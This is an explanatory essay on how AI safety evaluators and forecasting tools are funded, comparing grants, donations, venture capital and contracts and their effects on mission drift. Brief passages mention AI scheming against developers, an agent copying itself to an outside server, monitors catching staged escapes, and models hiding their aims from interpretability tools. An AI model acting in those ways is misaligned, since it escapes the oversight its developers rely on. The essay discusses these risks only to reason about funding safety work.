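# Venture capital and nonprofit AI safety and forecasting tools: incentives, dependence and ways to earn money

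## What these projects do and who pays for them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Forecasting here means assigning probabilities to future events and later checking how accurate those probabilities were. A small group of organisations builds websites, software and tests for people in these two fields, and most of them give away much of their work. Officials, researchers, journalists and AI companies use it, but the money usually comes from a foundation, a few wealthy donors, an investor, or a client who wanted a specific piece of work.

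Some of these projects have taken venture capital, which is money invested in a young company in exchange for a share of it. Venture capital funds rely on a few very large gains. Other projects get their money from grants, gifts or sales. Payers want different things in return, depending on the kind of project, its legal form and the kind of money.

### Four kinds of project

A forecasting platform collects probability estimates from many people, combines them, and compares them with what later happened. Metaculus, which opened in 2016, had gathered about 1.9 million predictions by late 2025. Its users enter probabilities directly and stake no money. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in outcomes with play money. If a share that pays one unit when the event happens trades at 0.30, the implied probability is about 30%.

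Tools for estimating under uncertainty help a person or team reason with numbers they know only roughly. Guesstimate is a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range. Someone planning a conference might enter 80 to 120 guests and $30 to $50 per guest. The program then draws thousands of random values from each range and multiplies them to show how widely the total cost might vary. Squiggle is a small programming language for the same kind of calculation. Both belong to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the institute's founder, Gooen (2026), announced that it would keep both tools running but stop developing new software.

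Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI developers' systems. METR tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, to measure what they can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. Transluce publishes evaluations and also makes Docent, a tool for analysing how agents behave. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as AI systems covertly pursuing aims at odds with their developers' intentions.

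The last kind is open-source AI tools, whose licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code, and the hubs where people share them. The main hub is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026. According to NVIDIA, more than 18 million people use the platform, and they share more than 3 million models there.

### Why a public forecast is hard to sell

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it without using it up and the supplier can't easily keep out people who don't pay. A forecast on an open web page fits this definition well.

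Suppose a forecast of next winter's hospital admissions costs $200,000 to produce, and 1,000 users each gain $2,000 from it because they plan their staffing better. The total gain is $2 million. If every user paid $200, the project would break even and each user would still be $1,800 ahead. But a user who pays nothing keeps the whole $2,000, so each user does better by not paying, unless their $200 decides whether the forecast is produced at all. Because all 1,000 users have the same incentive, the project can create $2 million of value and collect nothing.

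A paywall only partly solves the problem. If the project charges $500 and 400 people subscribe, it raises exactly the $200,000 it needs to make the forecast. But the other 600 users each miss out on $2,000 of value, or $1.2 million in total, even though giving them access would have cost almost nothing. The paywall is also easy to get around, because a subscriber can text a single percentage to someone else.

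If one user has enough at stake, that user can pay for the whole forecast. A hospital network that expected a forecast to save it $300,000 would commission it alone, and everyone else could read it free. Metaculus offers tournaments to organisations on roughly this basis, and cites its work on respiratory disease with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. *The State of Metaculus* (2025) reports that the CDC included aggregate probabilities from Metaculus in its outlook for the 2024–25 season. But clients commission forecasts on their own questions, so questions that matter a little to very many people still have no obvious buyer.

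This problem is worse for safety tests. The people who benefit from an honest test include everyone the system might harm, and nobody can charge them for it. The developer has both the money and a use for the result, but it also has a stake in what the evaluator finds. Good tests are also expensive. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR, which she founded, has to compete directly with AI companies for staff.

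Software lies somewhere in between. Metaculus rewrote its platform in 2024 and released the code, and *The State of Metaculus* counts a dozen organisations that have forked it (taken a copy to develop independently). They owe Metaculus nothing. But organisations that would rather not run their own servers can ask Metaculus for a private instance, which it can refuse to those who don't pay. Similarly, a hub can charge for storage and computing time because they are limited, even though copying a model file doesn't use it up. The Next Web (2026) put Hugging Face's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) at $150 million. An open project can therefore earn substantial revenue if it has something scarce to sell alongside what it gives away.

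### Five kinds of money

The usual terms are as follows, though a signed agreement can depart from any of them.

A grant is money that a foundation, a pooled fund or a public body gives for agreed work, without taking a share or expecting repayment. The funder may ask for reports and for proof that the money went to the agreed purpose. If it pays in instalments, it can hold back the next one when the project has not done what it promised, and it can decline to renew the grant at the end. Some grants can be spent on anything within the recipient's mission, while others are limited to a specific project. *Funders*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, includes both kinds from Coefficient Giving, the large US grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. Epoch received $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 and $2.74 million for a public tracker of data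 centres in March 2026. If Epoch decided the tracker was a mistake, it would normally have to ask before spending the $2.74 million on something else.

Donations often come from individuals and often have no conditions. A donor can stop giving at any time without explanation, but normally cannot take back what the project has already received. Donors may formally get nothing in return, but a project's staff will know who its largest donors are and where they work. Evaluators handle this differently. In 2025, Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts from their personal holdings, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

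Some projects also receive gifts in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses what it describes as significant free tokens, the units these companies use to measure how much their models are used. This help does not appear as a percentage of revenue, and the companies could presumably stop providing it.

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. Investors who buy it from the company cannot ask for their money back if they are disappointed, but they can refuse to fund the next round. They normally get cash for their equity through an exit, which is the sale or stock-market listing of the company. In return for their money, investors may ask for votes, regular information, a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. They also expect the company to become worth much more, because of the arithmetic of venture funds. Apollo Research (2026) raised a seed round, the first sizeable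 investment in a young company, led by the venture firm 50Y. Hugging Face has raised $395 million since its founding, by The Next Web's count. Its investors can now expect an exit through a sale to Nvidia. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's stockholders under the terms Nvidia filed with the US securities regulator, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*.

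A sale is payment for a product or subscription that the project offers to anyone on similar terms. Customers ask for features, reliability and support. They leave one at a time, usually when a subscription comes up for renewal, and losing one makes little difference to a project with thousands. No single customer has much influence over development, but together they can shift it a long way towards what they like, which non-paying users can't do.

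Under a service contract, one client pays for work it has specified. Metaculus, for example, will design a tournament, provide its Pro Forecasters (people with a strong record on the platform) or build a custom evaluation of a client's AI model. The client can let the contract lapse, or end it early if the terms allow. It may ask to choose the questions, set the deadline, keep the work confidential or see the results before publication. Such conditions are harmless for a company's internal planning, but they can defeat the purpose of a safety test that the public is meant to trust. For this reason, Transluce promises to disclose whether an evaluation was paid work. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

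### Legal forms, and two common mistakes

A nonprofit may earn money, including by selling products and services, but it has no owners to pay it to. In the United States it is usually a 501(c)(3) charity, named after the section of the tax code that exempts it. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, METR is a 501(c)(3) incorporated in Delaware, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable AI models. Transluce's policy allows it to sell evaluations and products. A nonprofit has to keep any surplus in the organisation, and it cannot sell equity because it has no shares. A US charity may also owe tax on a business unrelated to its purpose.

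Some projects have no charitable status of their own, or don't want the paperwork. They can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages grants for them, generally for a percentage of the money. A project can also hand over only some functions to a sponsor. According to QURI's *About*, the institute's own 501(c)(3) holds its key assets, while its sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities, handles operations and employment. Fiscal sponsorship spares a small team a lot of administration, but the team has to live with the sponsor's decisions.

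A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, not a charity. Like an ordinary company, it belongs to its shareholders, who can receive its profits and sell their shares, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC in January 2026, and it could sell shares to investors only because of that change. Metaculus became a PBC in 2022 and committed in its charter to foster the forecasting community, inform the decisions of people who serve the public good, and widen public access to forecasts. These are real obligations, but the directors have a lot of room to decide how much weight to give each one.

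An organisation's legal form also doesn't always show where its money comes from. Metaculus, for example, is a for-profit company that takes grants. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) records one of $2.75 million, awarded in April 2024. The table lists the legal form and funding of six of the organisations. Most entries are based on what the organisations publish, but the figures for Hugging Face come from the press.

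| Organisation | Legal form | Main known sources of money | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | PBC | Grants; services offered to organisations | April 2024 (Open Philanthropy); late 2025 (Metaculus) |
| QURI (Guesstimate, Squiggle) | Nonprofit with a fiscal sponsor | Grants and donations | June 2026 (Gooen) |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations and grants; a small European AI Office contract | 2026 (METR) |
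| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations, with 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | November 2026 (Transluce) |
| Apollo Research | PBC | Seed investment; some philanthropy | January 2026 (Apollo Research) |
| Hugging Face | Ordinary company; sale to Nvidia agreed but not closed | Venture capital; sales of about $150 million a year | September 2026 (The Next Web); December 2026 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026)) |

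### Three terms for judging the money

Incentive-compatible income is income that grows when a project carries out its mission well and does not grow when it carries it out badly. For example, an evaluator might charge developers a fee for each test. Careful work may bring it more clients, which meets the first condition. But if developers also prefer evaluators who find few problems, careless work can also increase its income, so the fee fails the second condition. Advertising on a forecasting site would fail too, because a popular question draws visitors whether or not the forecasts are good.

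Dependence risk is the risk that a project will change its work or shut down because it loses a payer or fears losing one. The definition includes fear because an evaluator who softens a report to please a funder has changed its work, even if the funder never threatened anything. A payer's share of income is only a rough guide to this risk, because the risk also depends on the project's costs. Gooen expects committed funding to cover the basic upkeep of QURI's software for at least four years, mainly because Guesstimate and Squiggle are cheap to run. That upkeep includes servers, maintenance and bookkeeping, but not even one full-time employee.

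Mission drift is the gradual shift of a project's work from its stated purpose towards what its payers reward. It can happen even when a project's income is secure. Gooen gave this worry as one reason for not turning QURI's tools into a business. He mainly wanted to help researchers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and he suspected that pursuing commercial customers would have got in the way. This was a prediction, so it doesn't count as an observed case. When a project does change its work after new money arrives, the cause can be hard to identify, because the payer may have wanted the change or the staff may have already planned it and looked for someone to fund it.

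## Working out what a venture investor needs from the project

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families commit money to a fund, the firm picks companies for it, and the fund pays these backers when the companies are sold or go public. So even a partner who loves a project's mission has to ask whether the project can grow big enough to make a real difference to the fund's returns.

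### One investment, step by step

A $100 million fund might pay $3 million for 20% of a company that makes forecasting software, which would value the whole company at $15 million, including the new money. When the company later raises more by issuing new shares, each existing owner's percentage shrinks (dilution). If it sells 20% of itself in the next round and 25% in the one after, and the fund buys no more shares, the fund's stake falls to 16% and then to 12%. Dilution also shrinks founders' stakes. NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), from the trade association of US venture firms, gives the example of a founder who goes from 100% to 70% after a seed round, then to 50% and 35%.

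Suppose this one company had to "return the fund", meaning bring in the whole $100 million by itself. A 12% stake is worth $100 million when the company sells for about $833 million. The company would need yearly revenue of about $83 million if buyers pay ten times revenue, or $167 million if they pay five times. A company with $3 million of revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year for eight years to reach even the lower figure.

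A $3 million investment has to return that much because the fund must make up for its costs and its failed investments. On the usual terms, which NVCA sets out, the firm charges 2% of the committed capital each year and keeps 20% of the profits above an agreed minimum. Over ten years the fees come to $20 million, which leaves $80 million to invest. To triple its backers' money, the fund has to collect about $350 million, because the firm keeps a fifth of the $250 million profit (ignoring the agreed minimum). Each dollar invested must therefore return more than $4 on average. Most companies return far less than that, so a few have to return much more.

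Investors know that most of their companies won't return the fund, but when they invest in a company, they want to believe that it could. *The Hit Rate* (2019), a post on the venture investor Fred Wilson's blog AVC, mentions the number of companies that do as one possible measure of a firm's success.

By comparison, a tool with $3 million of yearly revenue and $2.5 million of costs can survive indefinitely and may be a complete success for its users. If it paid out all its profit, the fund's 20% stake would bring in $100,000 a year, and the fund would need 30 years to get its $3 million back. If the company sold for ten times its yearly revenue, the fund would collect $6 million. That is double its investment but only 6% of what it owes its backers, and a company that has stopped growing is unlikely to sell for that much.

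### How skewed the returns are

The most widely quoted figures on venture returns come from Correlation Ventures, a venture firm that keeps a database of past outcomes. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) reports the firm's data on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Investors lost money on 65% of them. Only 10% returned at least five times the investment, and 4% returned at least ten times.

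Levine, a venture investor, used these figures to build an average fund. It would put $100 million into 20 companies and collect about $206 million before fees, a return of roughly 10% a year, which he considered poor for the risk. On average, 0.8 of a company would be a big winner, bringing in almost $100 million. If the fund missed that winner, its backers would lose money after fees. (Levine's text describes the winner as returning more than five times the investment, but 0.8 of 20 companies is 4%, the share that returned ten times.)

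Big winners have stayed rare, though the loss rate depends on the period and on whether one counts deals or dollars. An update, *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019), again reported that almost two thirds of financings lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times. Later posts in Correlation Ventures' *VC by the Numbers* report somewhat lower loss rates. For companies that exited in the decade before July 2023, nearly half of financings and 37% of the dollars lost money, while less than 4% of the dollars returned tenfold. Since the early 1990s, 5% of the invested capital has produced 63% of the industry's profits. The best funds also have bigger winners. In a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, investments that returned more than ten times averaged around 20 times in good funds and almost 70 times in great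 ones.

The Correlation data leave out small public-interest tools that simply keep running, because the firm counts an outcome only once a company has listed, been bought or gone out of business. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, scored each company by dividing the size of its next funding round by the size of its current one, and gave zero, the lowest possible score, to any company that raised nothing new within three years. They acknowledge that some of these companies may no longer have needed outside money. The simplification is reasonable for a venture dataset, since investors in this market are paying for growth and an exit. But a project that carried out a plan to break even and stop raising money would score zero on this measure.

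Knicker and colleagues' main finding is that investors' real portfolios were no more likely to have very high returns than randomly chosen ones. They took 26,522 start-ups (a total across three funding stages that probably counts some companies more than once), replaced each investor's choices with random picks from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The study uses funding amounts because it lacks valuations, and earlier research on fund performance did find signs of skill, so this doesn't settle whether investors can identify the companies that will earn very high returns. If they mostly can't, they have good reason to turn down any company that has no chance of earning them.

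The skew also affects the companies already in a portfolio. Correlation advises venture firms to work out which investments, about two in ten, could still make the fund a success, and to give those most of their time and, ideally, most of their money. A useful project that has stopped growing may therefore lose most of its investor's help while the investor keeps a vote on its board.

### The clock

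A venture fund usually lasts ten years, plus one or two more if its backers agree. NVCA reports that the median company that went public in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture funding, the longest on record. If a fund invests in its third year and the company takes that long, the money arrives towards the end of the fund's eleventh year.

In practice the deadline has become less strict. NVCA quotes an investment manager at the J. Paul Getty Trust, some of whose funds still hold companies after 15, 18 or even 20 years. Younger funds have also been slow to return cash. According to Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which covers 2,906 funds, only about a third of those that started in 2021 had paid anything back to their backers. A project shouldn't assume that these delays make investors patient, because a firm that has returned little cash finds it harder to raise its next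 fund and so may press harder for a sale.

The revenue target and the deadline for reaching it favour selling to large firms. Suppose a tool for AI safety researchers costs $1,000 per user per year. It would need 83,000 paying users to bring in $83 million a year, almost certainly more people than work in the field. At $20,000 per organisation, it would need about 4,150 customers, and most of them would have to be banks, insurers, consultancies and other large firms. The team would then build what those customers ask for and hire people to sell to them. This might still help the mission if the money pays for a better free version. But researchers would be a small part of the market, and the team would have to weigh features that only researchers want against features that bring in revenue.

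An exit usually gives a company a new owner. By NVCA's count, 1,396 of the 1,463 exits of US venture-backed companies in 2025 were mergers and acquisitions, and 49 were stock-market listings. Anyone deciding whether to take venture money should therefore consider who might buy the project and what that buyer would do with the parts that earn no money.

### What the contract gives the investor

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which comes with rights that the ordinary shares held by founders and staff don't have. One of these is the liquidation preference, the right to be repaid before founders and staff when the company is sold. Suppose investors put in $6 million for 30% of a company, and it later sells for $10 million. Their 30% would be worth $3 million, but the preference entitles them to $6 million, so founders and staff share $4 million instead of $7 million.

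Some contracts go further and make the preferred stock "participating", which means investors first take their money back and then take their percentage of the rest. The table shows the result for the same company at four sale prices.

| Sale price | Ordinary preference: investors / everyone else | Participating: investors / everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| $5M | $5M / $0 | $5M / $0 |
| $10M | $6M / $4M | $7.2M / $2.8M |
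| $20M | $6M / $14M | $10.2M / $9.8M |
| $50M | $15M / $35M | $19.2M / $30.8M |

With an ordinary preference, investors get $6 million at any sale price between $6 million and $20 million. Above $20 million, they do better by giving up the preference and taking their 30%. So they gain nothing by holding out for $15 million instead of accepting an offer of $8 million, although founders and staff would get $7 million more at the higher price.

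The same investors may be willing to take much more risk than the people who depend on the project. Suppose this company can sell for $20 million today, or spend its remaining cash on an expansion that has a one-in-ten chance of making it worth $300 million and otherwise ends in closure. Selling gives the investors $6 million. Expanding gives them $9 million on average, and a fund with dozens of similar investments can absorb the losses when most of them fail. Users can't spread their risk this way, and they have a nine-in-ten chance of losing the tool if the company expands.

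Preferred shareholders also typically get seats on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive, and a veto over new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter. An investor who cares about the mission can use the veto to protect it, for instance by stopping later managers from deleting a public purpose from the charter, but investors can also use it to stop the founders from adding a public purpose.

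These rights cause the most trouble for companies that did only moderately well. NVCA quotes Rohit Mittal, a founder and investor, on start-ups that raised $3 million to $4 million, built a real product and got stuck at $300,000 to $500,000 in yearly revenue. He says their investors lose interest, and the companies can't raise more, find a buyer or shut down cleanly. "These aren't bad businesses, they're just wrong cap tables," he writes (a cap table lists who owns which shares). This is one person's impression, without data, but it is relevant here because many forecasting and AI safety tools earn less than these start-ups.

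### What researchers have found inside venture-backed companies

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003), the classic study of venture capital contracts, examined the agreements for 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture firms, made between 1986 and 1999. Investors typically held about half of the equity and founders about 30%. Investors had a board majority in 25% of cases, founders in 14%, and neither side in the rest. At the first venture round, investors had a board majority in only 12% of cases, so a founder who keeps control in the first deal may lose it later.

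Many of the contracts also tied control to results. In 18% of the financings, voting control could switch depending on later events, such as whether the company met its targets. Under one agreement, the investors gained control if operating profit fell below an agreed amount. In 95% of the financings, investors had to give up their special rights after a sufficiently successful stock-market listing, typically at three times the share price they had paid. And 79% let the investors demand repayment after a set period, usually five years, although buyers of equity generally can't ask for their money back.

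The financial triggers are probably the most worrying part for a public-interest project. A team that drops a paywall so that hospitals can use its forecasts may serve its mission but miss that quarter's profit target. A project could try to negotiate a trigger based on, say, forecast accuracy, since 9% of financings depended on non-financial performance, compared with 17% on financial performance. But the sample is old and consists of ordinary commercial companies, and it came from firms the researchers already knew. It is good evidence that investors can get these rights, but much weaker evidence of how often today's investors ask for them. Kaplan and Stromberg also studied what the agreements allowed, so their results don't show how investors used their power.

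Hellmann and Puri (2002) collected data by hand on 170 Californian start-ups, including when venture money arrived and whether an outsider had replaced the founder as chief executive (described in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup*). Venture-backed companies were more likely to bring in an outside chief executive, and did so faster. Often the founder left the company altogether. Venture money was also associated with what Hellmann and Puri called professionalisation, such as building up a company's human resources. Their earlier work linked venture money to getting a product to market sooner, as *How Does Venture Capital Financing Improve Efficiency in Private Firms* also notes.

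It's hard to say how much of this the investors caused. They may choose companies that were about to mature anyway, and founders also leave for their own reasons. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that some leave because they think the company's prospects are dim, and others because they only enjoy the early stages. The rate of founder replacement is also uncertain. *What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder* gives a range of 20% to 40%.

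None of this research is about forecasting platforms or AI evaluators, and a new chief executive won't necessarily change the mission. But the risk of founders being replaced probably applies to these projects too. In a small project, the commitment to free access or honest reporting may depend on one or two people, so a contract that lets others replace them also puts that commitment at risk. Venture funding would probably also speed up hiring and product launches, which would benefit many small projects.

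### Research laboratories without products

Although venture investors need growth, they have recently given a lot of money to laboratories that sell nothing. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent AI laboratories that researchers had founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. The best known is Safe Superintelligence Inc, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded in June 2024. It says its only product is a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system that is both safe and far more capable than people. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, and at one point investors valued it at $32 billion.

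These cases show that venture investors don't always insist on early revenue. A team with a strong enough reputation can raise money for years of research, and a stated concern for safety evidently doesn't scare investors away.

But the fund arithmetic still applies to the neolabs, whose investors seem to be betting on an enormous outcome much more than being patient. Investors who buy in at $32 billion and want ten times their money need the company to be worth $320 billion, or more if their stake is diluted. They can accept having no product for now because they think the eventual product might be among the most valuable ever made. The laboratories are so young that nobody has yet seen what their investors do in year eight if there is still nothing to sell.

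A forecasting tool can't easily offer that bet, because it earns little from forecasts anyone can read for free. A forecasting company might get much bigger by taking bets with real money, but its income would then depend on how much people trade. An evaluator has a more plausible route if it can turn its tests into software for the many companies that use AI agents. Apollo Research persuaded investors to fund a seed round, but it is far too early to know whether it can reach the size they need.

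### Funds that care about AI safety

Some venture funds say they invest to make AI safer, and a founder might hope they would accept lower returns. *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, lists about a dozen such investors. It gives no numerical return target for any of them, so the discussion below relies on its descriptions of their aims.

The funds' descriptions differ a good deal. Auspicious Fund is "committed to delivering financial returns" while building a beneficial future, and Mythos Ventures looks for companies with defensible strategies that can keep growing after AI reaches human level. Both sound close to the ordinary venture capital model. Macroscopic Ventures, which aims to reduce suffering, makes grants to nonprofits as well as investments in companies, so it can presumably give a grant to a project that would make a bad investment.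 Metaplanet, founded by Jaan Tallinn, is an evergreen fund, which means it has no fixed end date and so no deadline for returns. But it uses its profits to support AI safety nonprofits, so it still has a reason to want large profits.

If the fund had a lower target, the company could sell for much less. Suppose a fund only wants its money back, ignoring fees, and puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Roughly in line with Levine's 65%, 13 of them fail and return nothing. The other seven must return a total of $100 million, a little under three times what the fund paid for them. For the $3 million stake in the forecasting company, the same multiple requires a sale at about $43 million if there is no later dilution, or about $71 million if the stake has shrunk to 12%. At ten times revenue, a $43 million sale requires revenue of $4.3 million, which is not far above what the small self-sustaining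 tool already earns.

The same tool can be a hopeless investment for one fund and a reasonable one for another, and a founder can't tell which from the word "safety" on a fund's website. It's better to ask the fund what multiple of its investment it needs from a company that does well, when it must return cash to its own backers, and whether it would let the company buy back the fund's shares out of profits if nobody wants to acquire the company.

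## Testing whether customers will pay for what the mission needs

Even a fund with modest targets needs the companies it backs to find customers, and customers pay for what helps them. A project's mission may need something else, such as a test for a kind of failure that no customer has encountered yet. People who work on AI safety disagree about how often a company can sell what the mission needs.

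### The case for selling

In *some for profit ai alignment org ideas* (2023), Eric Ho argued for safety companies shortly before he co-founded one. He had already co-founded a recruiting company that raised about $80 million. He argued that a safety company with venture money could grow much faster than a nonprofit, because donations wouldn't limit its growth, and that it would attract people whom nonprofits don't reach. He guessed, by comparison with finance and cybersecurity, that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending would go to risk and compliance. At 5%, every $100 billion spent on AI would bring in $5 billion for companies that make it safer, or at least help their customers comply with regulations.

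A larger pool of money also gives a project more people to ask for funding. Only a few grantmakers can pay for an expensive safety project, so a team they turn down may have no other source of money. A start-up can approach dozens of investors, although most of them will want growth.

Advocates also argue that customers expose useless work. A team might spend three years on a tool for testing AI models because its grantmaker likes the progress reports, even though hardly anyone uses the tool. If the team tried to sell it for $20,000 a year, it would probably learn within months that few people want it. Researchers who depend on grants also have reasons to drift from the mission, since they need conference papers and renewals. Some advocates think it's often good when customers push a company away from its original plan, because the plan may have been wrong.

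This argument works well when the people who benefit from a tool would also be the ones buying it. Otherwise, poor sales are weak evidence that the tool isn't useful. The public hospital forecast described earlier was worth $2 million to its users and could still earn nothing. A tool may also sell badly because few people have heard of it. Good sales show that customers want the product, but not that it makes anyone else safer.

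### The case against

Critics of for-profit safety work accept that donors distort a project, but they think customers distort it much more. They argue that someone who donates to AI safety usually shares roughly the same goals as the project and may only be wrong about how to reach them, while a customer wants their own problem solved, so more money only speeds up work on the wrong thing. One reader of Ho's post replied to this kind of worry that researchers could do better work if they ignored profits, but only if somebody else was paying them. That is a fair reply for a team that the main grantmakers have already turned down, but it doesn't help a team choose between a grant and an investment when it can have either.

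Another objection is that companies will do the profitable safety work anyway. A commenter on *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* thought that people worried about the big picture didn't need to work on the profitable parts of alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). Ho's list of business ideas partly supports this. In the market for monitoring AI models, he listed several start-ups that had each raised roughly $50 million to $100 million, as well as Datadog and New Relic, which already monitored ordinary software for many companies. A safety-minded founder who entered that market might mostly build what others were about to build.

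Advocates answer that markets can leave profitable gaps open for years, and that releasing a safety product even six months sooner could matter while AI is changing so fast. These arguments are more convincing when nobody sells the product yet. In a crowded market, the founder needs to name something useful that competitors leave out and explain why they would keep leaving it out.

In a comment on Ho's post, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave two examples of how a company with good intentions might drift from its mission. In one, a company builds a product only to pay for safety research. When it has to choose, it moves its best people to the product, because the company would fail without it. In the other, a company sets out to evaluate the most advanced AI models but finds that only a few developers make them, while many other businesses would pay well for tests of their less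 advanced systems. Hobbhahn's main fear was that the drift is easy to rationalise because each step can be reasonable. By the time anyone objects, some investors have joined only for the product and some staff only want to ship it.

Ho agreed that the fit between a safety company's business model and its mission is critical, and that its culture and investors also matter a lot. Hobbhahn didn't think the problem was hopeless either. He advised founders to take money only from funders who understand and accept the mission, and to build a team that will push back when the work stops being relevant to safety. His company has since raised venture money. Its website now advertises a product called Watcher alongside Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces evaluation work at OpenAI.

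Founders may also start making decisions to please investors before they have any customers. They might choose a research topic because it sounds like a large market, or take as much risk as a fund that owns shares in dozens of companies. Advocates reply that every organisation has to please its funders, so founders should look for investors with longer horizons and better judgement. But a founder who needs to pay salaries next month may not be able to choose between investors.

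### Why paying for visible work can crowd out the rest

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a closely related problem in 1991, in which an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker spend more time on it and less on the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, have less reason to encourage curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. If both tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

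The same idea applies to a safety company in a simplified form. Suppose a company makes monitoring software and has *N* staff. Of these, *x* do work that customers can see, such as dashboards and support, and *y* look for rare failures that customers can't see. Each person on visible work brings in *p* of income, and each person on hidden work brings in *q*. The team also cares about its mission, which needs both kinds of work, so the mission's value is *x* times *y*. The number *m* is the weight the team gives to the mission. The team chooses *x* and *y* to make this total as large as possible:

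*p* × *x* + *q* × *y* + *m* × *x* × *y*, where *x* + *y* = *N*

Moving one person from hidden to visible work raises income by *p* − *q*. Once more than half the staff do visible work, each further move also costs the mission something, and the cost grows as the split becomes more uneven. The best choice for the team is where the gain and the cost balance:

*x* − *y* = (*p* − *q*) / *m*

So the imbalance depends on the gap between what customers pay for visible and hidden work, and on how much the team cares about the mission. The table covers the case where customers pay nothing extra for hidden work (*q* = 0).

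| Situation | Staff (*N*) | Income per person on visible work (*p*) | Weight on the mission (*m*) | Visible work | Hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grant that doesn't depend on visible results | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Customers, but no growth | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Customers, and twice the staff | 20 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Twice the staff, who care less about the mission | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 18 | 2 |

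The numbers are invented to illustrate what the two sides disagree about. In the second row, work for customers takes two people away from the search for rare failures. In the third, the company favors customers' work just as heavily, but it has grown enough that eight people do the hidden work, compared with five under the grant. This is the best argument for safety companies. In the last row, the company is the same size, but its new investors and staff care a quarter as much about the mission as the founders did, and only two people still do the hidden work, which is close to what Hobbhahn feared.

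Some grants work differently from the one in the first row. A grantmaker who renews funding based on how many papers a team publishes is also paying for visible work. Hidden work sometimes improves the visible product, which puts *q* above zero and narrows the gap. A company can also raise *q* by finding a way to show customers the hidden work.

### Three questions about the payer

Ho thought a safety company could best protect itself by earning as much of its money as possible in ways that fit its mission. To test whether a company can do this, a founder or funder can ask whether the people who would pay receive the benefit, can tell good work from bad, and lose if the product fails.

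If most of the benefit goes to other people, the payer will buy too little or nothing. If the payer can't judge the work, *q* in the model is close to zero. The question about losses identifies buyers who benefit from having the product whether or not it works. A company that buys a safety certificate to reassure a regulator gets what it paid for as soon as the certificate arrives. If the test behind it was poor, other people may bear most of the harm.

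A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds might buy monitoring software that warns it when the agent tries to pay the wrong person. The shop benefits from the warnings, and if the software misses a wrong payment, the shop loses money and notices. The market should work quite well for everyday mistakes like these, and a company that improves its software should earn more.

It works much less well for rare failures. Suppose that among 1,000 customers, one agent a year does something dangerous, such as copying itself to an outside server. In any given year, 999 of those customers would see no difference between a monitor that would catch this and one that wouldn't. The customer whose agent copied itself might also lose very little if the copy attacks somebody else. Ho expected that monitoring could warn of dangerous capabilities, but that most of what companies monitored would be mundane.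 One solution is to stage the failure. If a customer, or a tester it trusts, runs 50 fake escapes and one monitor catches 45 while a rival catches 10, the customer can see the difference and may pay for it. But this only covers the kinds of failure that somebody thought to stage.

An interpretability tool helps people understand how an AI model works internally, and its customers might be AI developers or scientists who use AI models. A developer who uses the tool to make a model invent fewer facts can count the errors before and after, and has a reason to fix them because continued errors lose users. A scientist who uses it to make a biological discovery can check the discovery against new data. But if a developer uses the tool to look for hidden aims in a model and finds none, the developer can't easily tell whether the tool looked in the right place, because a model that hides its aims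 well may, for now, behave just like one that has none. The developer would suffer if the result was wrong, but most of the harm might fall on other people. So the market supports the tool's ordinary uses better than the one that matters most for safety. Safety researchers might still gain a lot if both kinds of use rely on the same methods.

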